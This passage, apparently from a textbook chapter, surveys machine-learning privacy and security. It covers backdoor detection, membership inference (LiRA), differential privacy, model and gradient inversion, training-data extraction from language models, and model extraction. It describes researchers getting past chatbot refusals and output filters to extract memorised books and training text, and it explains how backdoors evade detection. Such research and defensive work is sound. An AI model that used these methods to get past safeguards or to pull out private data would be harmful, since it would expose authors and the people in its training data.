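Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every input to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Activation Clustering examines the training data by comparing the network's internal values for items with the same label, assuming that poisoned items form a separate group. Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in the same kind of values. STRIP checks inputs while the model is running by blending each one with random clean images. The model's predictions then vary for an ordinary image but stay on the attacker's chosen class for an image with a strong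 trigger.

Wenger and colleagues tried all four methods on their face recognition models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse identified and the share of poisoned pictures that each of the other methods detected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
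| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean pictures, so it did no better than guessing. Real objects produce values inside the model much like those ordinary faces produce, and the objects fade when STRIP blends two pictures. Removing the pictures that Spectral Signatures caught and retraining the model lowered the attack's success by less than two percentage points, because enough poisoned pictures remained.

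These methods work better against the triggers they were designed for. A survey by Abbasi and colleagues reports that data filters and trigger reconstruction work against many attacks that reuse one visible patch. They work less well when the trigger differs for each image, since there is no single pattern to reconstruct. Filtering the training data can't find a backdoor planted by editing the weights. For those attacks, the survey recommends checking where a model came from, auditing its weights and protecting the hardware it runs on.

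A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Fine-pruning deletes units that stay inactive on clean inputs, which may include those that respond to the trigger, and then retrains the network briefly. It requires data that the developer knows to be clean. Retraining only the last layers may not be enough, as in the Swedish road sign example. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the attack success rate, so it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked.

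## Membership inference: was this record in the training data?

Unlike poisoning and backdoors, which change what a model learns, most privacy attacks leave the model unchanged and use its outputs to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a photograph, and wants to know whether the training data included it.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

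1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records, and picks one more record, z.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to add z to the training set.
3. The challenger trains a model and gives the attacker z and access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses whether z was in the training set.

The attacker also knows what the population looks like. To save computation, experimenters usually train one model and test the attacker on many records from inside and outside its training set.

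The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the membership advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

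### When a correct guess does harm

A correct guess does harm if membership itself is sensitive. Suppose a clinic trains a network to recognise a genetic disorder from its patients' faces. Anyone who has a colleague's clinic photograph and confirms that it was in the training set learns that the colleague was a patient there. Membership reveals less if the training set also includes healthy volunteers photographed by the clinic. A network trained on police custody photographs could reveal an arrest in the same way.

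Finding that a picture was in a training set collected from public websites usually reveals only that the picture was online, and a photograph of a road sign seldom reveals anything about a person. The attack also has legitimate uses. *Gap-K%* (2026), a paper on detecting training text, mentions checking training sets for copyrighted material and leaked test questions.

The game concerns a specific record rather than a person, so someone who has only a holiday snapshot of the colleague may learn nothing from the clinic's model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes membership from what a model reveals about everyone. If the clinic's network links certain facial features to the disorder, anyone can apply that link to people who were never patients, and the developer can't prevent this without making the network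 useless.

### A threshold on the loss

Training lowers the loss on members, so the simplest attack calls a record a member if L(θ, x, y) < τ for some threshold τ. Yeom and colleagues showed how attacks of this kind depend on overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. In one version, the attacker answers "non-member" with probability L/B, where B is the largest possible loss. The advantage is then exactly

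(average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B.

If the loss just counts errors, a model with 100% accuracy on training data and 92% on new data gives this attacker an advantage of 0.08, which means 54% of its guesses are correct. Overfitting is enough to cause leakage, but a model can also leak without it. Yeom and colleagues also built a malicious training program whose models perform normally on new data but reveal membership in response to secret queries.

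A single loss threshold is a poor way to identify members with confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested one on a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), and it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because an easy picture has a low loss whether or not the developer trained on it.

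### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues had earlier used machine learning to find the signs of membership. A shadow model is a surrogate model whose training data the attacker knows. The attack has four steps:

1. Gather or generate records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of this data, in the same way as the target if possible.
3. Query each shadow model with records from inside and outside its training set, and mark the answers "in" or "out".
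4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and apply it to the target's answer for z.

The tests used models built by Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, with equal numbers of members and non-members. On a Google model that sorted shoppers into 100 types, 93.5% of the records the attack flagged as members were members, a measure called precision. Precision was still 89.6% with artificial shadow data generated by querying the target, but the attack then found only about half of the members. On a model trained on 10,000 Texas hospital stays, precision was 65.7% overall and above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted.

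The shopping model was overfitted, with 99.9% accuracy on training data and 65.6% on new data. On a census model with almost no such gap and only two classes, the attack did no better than guessing. But overfitting isn't the only cause of leakage, since one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than the Google model but leaked less.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to allow for the fact that some records are easier than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with z and half without. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to z's correct label, and computes

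φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each group, gets the score φ* from the target model, and calculates

Λ = N(φ*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ*; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the normal curve at φ*. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker calls z a member.

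Suppose the target model's score for a photograph is 5, a probability of 99.3%. If shadow models trained on the photograph average 6 and shadow models trained without it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is Λ = e⁴ ≈ 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier photograph, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. The same score gives Λ ≈ 0.84, which is weak evidence against membership. A loss threshold would give the same result for both photographs because the target's loss is the same on each.

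The table compares the attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% and gives each one's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | True positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, CIFAR-100 | Correct guesses, CIFAR-10 | Correct guesses, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
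| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

LiRA's lead is modest in average accuracy but very large in true positives. Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest is a serious threat to the people it identifies. Yet it has the same average accuracy as an attack that seriously threatens no one because it is right only 50.05% of the time about everybody.

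LiRA takes more compute than a loss threshold. For the CIFAR results, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours altogether. An attacker can reuse the same shadow models for many records. A version that needs less compute uses only models trained without z, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target.

### Why false positives matter so much

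Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but an attacker who wants to know which of a town's residents attended a clinic faces far more non-members. If a share π of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose there is 1 member among 1,000 candidates, the true positive rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. The attacker can expect 0.1 correct accusations and about 1 false one, so only about 9% of accusations are right. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would be right 99% of the time.

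A stricter threshold finds fewer members but makes each flagged record more likely to be one. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's true positive rate fell from 8.4% to 2.2% when Carlini and colleagues lowered the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001%. With 1 member per 1,000 candidates, that change would raise the share of flagged records that are members from about 8% to 69%.

Real attackers may struggle to set such a strict threshold. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) point out that earlier tests chose the threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider doesn't have. They also argue that the target models were more overfitted than a careful developer would allow. They retrained such models with stronger measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images more, and then also started from a pretrained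 network. The table gives LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold still set on the target's data.

| Data | Training | Accuracy on new data | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 98.7% | 0.27% |
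| Traffic signs | Less overfitting, pretrained network | 98.9% | 0.11% |

The last figure is close to what guessing would give. These measures reduced leakage and also improved accuracy, so a developer has good reason to use them. LiRA also became less reliable when Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold using only shadow models. For the second CIFAR-10 model in the table, with 1% of candidates being members and an intended false positive rate of 0.001%, on average about 67% of the records LiRA identified as members really were members. This share varied greatly between target models, and repeated runs often identified different records as members.

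None of their datasets contained faces or medical records, and their averages could hide a few people whose unusual records leak much more. Starting from a pretrained network protects only the records used for fine-tuning, not those used for pretraining.

### The dispute over language models

Membership inference is harder against large language models. Developers usually train on most of the text only a few times, so each document has little effect on the model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that near-copies also make membership ambiguous, because a text that was never in the training set may overlap heavily with one that was.

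Training even one shadow model of this size takes a lot of compute, so early attacks mostly relied on the target's own loss. Some compared that loss with how much a compression program could shrink the text, or with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. Several papers reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5.

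Many of these results came from flawed tests in which researchers took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. A text that mentions an event from 2024 can't have been in a 2023 training set, so anyone could sort many of the texts without using the model. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the attacks often barely beat guessing. This left open whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked very little.

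In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on web text, with training sets of up to 50 million documents, and used 128 shadow models for most attacks. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection.

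LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model was trained for one pass through an amount of text suited to its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition increased leakage. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 with one pass through the full training set to 0.744 with two passes through half of it. Longer documents and those that came late in training also tended to be more exposed.

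In one test, half of the candidate documents were in the training data. Of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in it, 713 were. If only 1 in 1,000 candidates had been in the training data, a selection that favored members just as strongly would have been right about 0.25% of the time. Hayes and colleagues also could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability, so detecting a document and recovering its text are separate problems.

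The study makes it unlikely that poor attack design alone explains the earlier failures. But its largest model is small by current standards, and documents repeated in the training data could leak more. Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes a new black-box method and describes the overlap between members and non-members as a continuing obstacle. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a benchmark that controls for confounders, the irrelevant differences that spoiled earlier tests.

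### Differential privacy

Measures against overfitting make known attacks less effective but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy, which also limits what a few poisoned items can do, provides a guarantee against every possible attack. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ.

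A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

The usual way to achieve this in deep learning is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent with two extra steps. For each batch, the developer computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record and clips it, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C. The developer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights with

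(1/b) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ],

where b is the batch size. Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Each update reveals a little more, so ε grows as training continues.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain z, let S′ contain another record in its place, and let Y be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". Then Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] is the true positive rate and Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] is the false positive rate, so

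TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, differential privacy with ε = 1 limits an attack's true positive rate to about 0.27%, plus δ. If 1 in 1,000 candidates is a member and δ is negligible, at most about 0.27% of the records the attack labels as members are members. For ε = 8, multiplying the false positive rate by e^ε (about 2,981) gives a limit of 298%, which is no constraint. Applying the definition to "non-member" answers lowers the limit only to 99.97%. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist known attacks well, but the privacy proof doesn't guarantee it.

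Yeom and colleagues proved a related limit, that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ is zero. This limit is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.69, because the advantage can never be more than 1.

Strong privacy reduces accuracy, because clipping and noise also hide details that the model needs. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no extra data, compared with about 94% for the ordinary models that Jebreel and Sánchez trained from scratch. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model from 2025, has a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Developers lose less accuracy if they start from a model pretrained on public data and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining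 data.

### Leakage from adversarial training

Defending a model against adversarial examples can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of membership guesses that were correct. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

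| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, 38 people | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training makes the network's predictions stable around each training image, but less so around new images. Under attack, the face network still recognised 99.0% of its training pictures but only 77.6% of new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap by turning z into an adversarial example and checking how confident the network remains in the correct label. Song and colleagues tested five other defences, three of which come with proofs of robustness, and all five also increased leakage.

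They measured average accuracy, using the best possible threshold for each attack, so the results don't show how many people an attacker could identify with few false positives. The effect may also depend on the data and the method. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that, in a simple setting, adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk of overfitting. The most robust CIFAR-10 network today was trained with 300 million synthetic images, which may have reduced its overfitting to individual photographs. A robust face recognition network trained on only a few thousand pictures from a clinic would not have that protection.

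## Recovering training data from a model

An attacker who tests whether a record was in the training data already has that record. In the attacks below, the attacker lacks some or all of the content and tries to recover it. Researchers distinguish four kinds by what the attacker learns.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | What a class or person looks like | A face to go with a name that a classifier can return |
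| Attribute inference | One missing field of a record that the attacker otherwise knows | A patient's genetic marker |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole training set | The share of women among the people photographed |
| Training data extraction | Actual training items, exactly or nearly | A paragraph, a phone number or a photograph |

Older papers use these names differently. In 2014, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues attacked a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They called the attack model inversion, though it fits the definition of attribute inference. An attacker who knows a patient's age, medical details and dose can try each version of a gene in the model and keep the one that best explains the dose. The guess may be just as good for patients outside the training data, because the model has learned how the gene affects doses in general. Yeom and colleagues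 therefore measure attribute inference by how much better the guesses are for training records than for new ones.

An attacker can adapt the shadow-model attack to property inference by training some models on data with the property and others on data without it. Property inference doesn't necessarily expose any individual, but someone who learns that a malware detector was trained on very little ransomware knows where it is likely to be weak.

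### A recovered face that copies no photograph

Model inversion can reveal what a person in the training data looks like without copying any one picture. For example, an outsider might recover a face from a company's staff-recognition network that colleagues recognise as a particular employee's, even though none of her training photographs has the same pose, lighting or expression. Training data extraction recovers copies or near-copies of the training items themselves. In 2023, Carlini and others got Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce near-copies of about a hundred training pictures.

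The recovered face is still a leak from the training data. The network could learn Anna's face only from pictures of her, and the outsider now knows what she looks like, which her name did not reveal. But the leak is about Anna rather than a particular photograph, since a network trained on other pictures of her would probably have given a similar face. The leak does little harm if her portrait is already on the company's website, but much more if a clinic labelled its classes with patient numbers and the face identifies a patient.

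If a class contains many people, the attack produces a blend that identifies nobody. The attack also often produces a picture that gets a high score for Anna's name but doesn't look like her.

### Searching for the input that fits a name

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes the attack on a face classifier. The attacker knows a name y that the classifier can return, and searches for the image with the highest score for it:

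1. Start with a blank image x.
2. Run it through the classifier and read p_y(x), the share that the classifier gives to y.
3. Compute how the cost 1 − p_y(x) would change with each pixel.
4. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, keeping its value within the valid range.
5. Repeat until the cost stops falling.

Model inversion is almost the same procedure as a targeted adversarial attack, but it has no original image and no limit on the change. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient from queries. Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from small networks trained on small grey pictures. With deeper networks, the search tends to end in patterns that score highly but look like noise to a person.

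### Lifelike faces and inflated success rates

Image generators get around this problem by restricting the search to realistic faces. A generator G, trained on public photographs, turns a list of numbers w into a picture. As Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, recent attacks generally

minimise over w: −ln p_y(G(w)) + λR(w),

where R penalises unrealistic pictures and λ is the weight of that penalty. The attacker follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and adjusts w instead of the pixels.

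Papers on these attacks have reported success rates above 90%. They usually counted an attack as successful when a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target, also gave the recovered face the right name. Ho and colleagues checked this by showing each recovered face to Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts pictures and text, along with four real photographs of the person, and asking whether all the pictures showed the same individual. The table gives some of their results. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs.

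| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's training pictures | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ, public photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ, public photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces, faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ, public photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
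| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |

Gemini's figure stayed below 80% in all 27 setups. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to transfer. In one test, they gave a second classifier recovered faces that did not look like the target person. It assigned 89.04% of them to the target, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of strangers. The recovered faces therefore contain patterns that fool both classifiers, much as transferred adversarial examples do.

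Gemini also makes errors on real photographs, where it accepted 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching ones. The 1.6% success rate for the generator trained on artworks is below that 4.41%, so the attack may have recovered nobody in that case. The highest rates came from generators trained on pictures from the same collection as the private ones, and a real attacker may not have such pictures. Even so, a 28% success rate is a serious leak for the people whose faces are recovered correctly.

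### Rebuilding a face from a stored template

A face recognition system stores a list of numbers, called a template, for each enrolled person. An attacker who steals a template s can look for a realistic picture x that maximises cos(f(x), s), where f is the recognition network. Some attackers train a separate network to turn templates into faces, but *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack that uses a ready-made image generator instead. Its targets include DCTDP and PartialFace, two recognition models designed to resist inversion.

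Template inversion works even on people who enrolled after training, so protecting the training set does not prevent the inversion of stolen templates. People also cannot change their faces after a theft as they could change a password.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a reconstructed face as a success only if a different recognition model matches it to the real person. This guards against images that fool only the model under attack. But the required similarity is low, at 0.1051 for ArcFace and 0.1111 for AdaFace, the two models used for checking. Paik and Hwang needed about 0.18 on ElasticFace to keep false matches to 1 in 1,000. Similarity scales differ between models, but a face that passes the 2026 paper's test might still be rejected by a recognition system with a stricter threshold.

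### Recovery from gradients during training

Privacy attacks don't have to wait for a finished model. In federated learning, the update that a participant sends to the server can reveal the data behind it. The simplest case is a network whose first layer computes z = Wx + b from an input x. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight between unit i and pixel j is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂bᵢ) · xⱼ.

The server receives both gradients, so it can divide the weight's gradient by the bias's to get the pixel's value. If the gradients are 0.04 and 0.05, the value is 0.8. One active unit is enough to recover the whole picture exactly. If the participant averages the gradients over 64 pictures, the same division gives only a weighted blend of them.

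For other networks, the attacker starts with a dummy input x′ and label y′, and adjusts them to minimise

‖∇L(θ, x′, y′) − g‖²,

where g is the gradient that the participant sent. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Zhu and colleagues with near-perfect recovery from shallow networks by this method. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), later attacks have extended it to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to text.

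These demonstrations may overstate the danger to real systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers and object detectors against a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. The researchers judged recovery unlikely in modern setups tuned for performance, even when an update came from a single image. Their result does not cover text, or a server that alters the model it sends out so that the updates leak more. Participants can encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total.

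### Text that language models reproduce

A classifier returns a few scores, but a generative model can output a training item directly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages they suspected were memorized. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data, and some contained people's contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to output training text. The longest exact match was just over 4,000 characters.

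The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a single attempt can give a misleading result. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the model's probabilities for each of the 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. A passage passes if every token has a probability of 90%, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%, but fails at 80% per token, which gives about 0.001%.

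They ran this test on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, starting about every ten characters through 200 books. The table shows what share of two books consists of passages that reach a given probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
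| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The models had memorised hardly anything of most books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorised a few books almost completely. Cooper and colleagues got it to generate nearly all of the Harry Potter book starting from the first few words. Lucky guesses don't explain the results, because passages from books published after the models' training scored less than a trillionth of the threshold, except for copyright notices and popular quotations.

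### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies train commercial chatbots to refuse such requests, and often filter their answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They supplied a book's opening words, asked for the exact continuation and kept asking for more. Two of the chatbots refused at first, so the researchers submitted randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives the best runs for the same Harry Potter book.

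| System | Altered requests | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost after the first request worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, although Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. Even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. The researchers used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from its weights.

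### What counts as memorised

The amount of text that can be extracted depends heavily on the test. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that allowing small differences from the original raises the extractable share of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, so requiring an exact match misses copies that a reader would recognise at once.

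A deeper disagreement is whether reproducing a text is enough. A model may complete a common phrase without having learned it from the document in question. Counterfactual memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates from earlier work, compares models trained with and without the text x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without it.

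If the averages are 95% and 90%, the model could mostly predict the text without that record. If they are 80% and 0%, as they might be for a phone number, it learned the text from the record. LiRA makes the same comparison and has the same drawback. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this comparison requires the training data and repeated training, while a test of recall needs only the model and the text.

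The counterfactual definition suits questions about the effect of one document, but it can mislead about what the weights contain. If a song appears on a thousand websites, any one copy would score close to zero, because the model would learn the song from the rest without it. For a songwriter or someone whose address has leaked, it matters more whether the model can reproduce the text.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so it could store about 675 megabytes, or about 2,500 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Models therefore can't store most of a modern training set, but they have more than enough capacity to store famous books.

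### Defences and what they leave in the weights

Removing duplicates before training makes memorisation less likely, because models memorise repeated text more easily. One copy still remains, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that models memorise even heavily deduplicated text. They can also piece a passage together from near-copies, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), so searching for exact duplicates isn't enough. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but the limit on a book that appears in many records is many times higher.

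An output filter compares a model's answers with protected text and blocks matches. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives no protection once someone publishes or steals the weights. A filter for exact matches also lets through lightly altered copies. Ahmed and colleagues got past Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted material by changing their settings and instructions.

Training a chatbot to refuse also leaves the memorized text in the model. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all refuse to recite long passages. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning them on some of an author's books made them recall the author's other books word for word again, though the researchers had kept those books out of the fine-tuning data.

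Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen a record. The certain way is to retrain without the record and all its copies. This takes less work if the developer used partitioned training, as some do against poisoning, because only the affected models need retraining. Approximate methods adjust the finished model, for instance by reversing the usual training step:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ, x).

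This raises the loss on x, but a high loss doesn't prove that the information is gone. A different prompt or further fine-tuning may bring the text back, and an unusually high loss can suggest that x was in the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a method called Memorization Sinks, which gives each sequence its own set of units during training so that a developer can remove them later. The method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained without it.

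### When the law treats a model as containing the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have reason to claim that their models are anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out the position of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

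A low average extraction rate is not enough to satisfy the words "for any data subject", since one person's data may be as easy to extract as the Harry Potter book. An output filter may not be enough either, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model. A publicly available model may need to resist more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use.

The EDPB also notes in its opinion that personal data obtained from a model may be accurate or inaccurate, because the model infers them statistically. A recovered face labelled with Anna's name could therefore be personal data even if it copies no photograph and is a poor likeness. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

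On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a copyright case against OpenAI over lyrics by nine songwriters. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the judges treated the lyrics as reproductions both when memorised in the model and when they appeared in its answers. An exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

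A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. In the United States, two judges found in 2025 that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges mentioned the lack of compelling evidence that the models could output copies of the plaintiffs' books. Extraction tests can now provide that evidence for some books, but Cooper and colleagues argue that each author would have to prove it separately, because memorisation varies so much between books.

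## Model extraction: copying a model through its answers

A model's answers can reveal its weights as well as its training data. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to somebody else's model and uses the answers to build a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three aims, where F is the target model and G is the copy:

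- Functional equivalence: G(x) = F(x) for every possible input x.
- Fidelity: G gives the same label as F as often as possible on a chosen kind of input, including when F is wrong.
- Task accuracy: G gives the correct label as often as possible, even where F does not.

Functional equivalence is the closest an attacker can get to the exact parameters, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, if a unit replaces negative values with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the model's answers.

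The other two aims conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If F gets 90% of inputs right and G gets 95% right, they must disagree on at least 5% of inputs. A company that wants a free substitute would prefer the more accurate copy, but someone planning to evade F needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as F.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple classifier with d inputs, d weights w and a constant b. It returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which rearranges to

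ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

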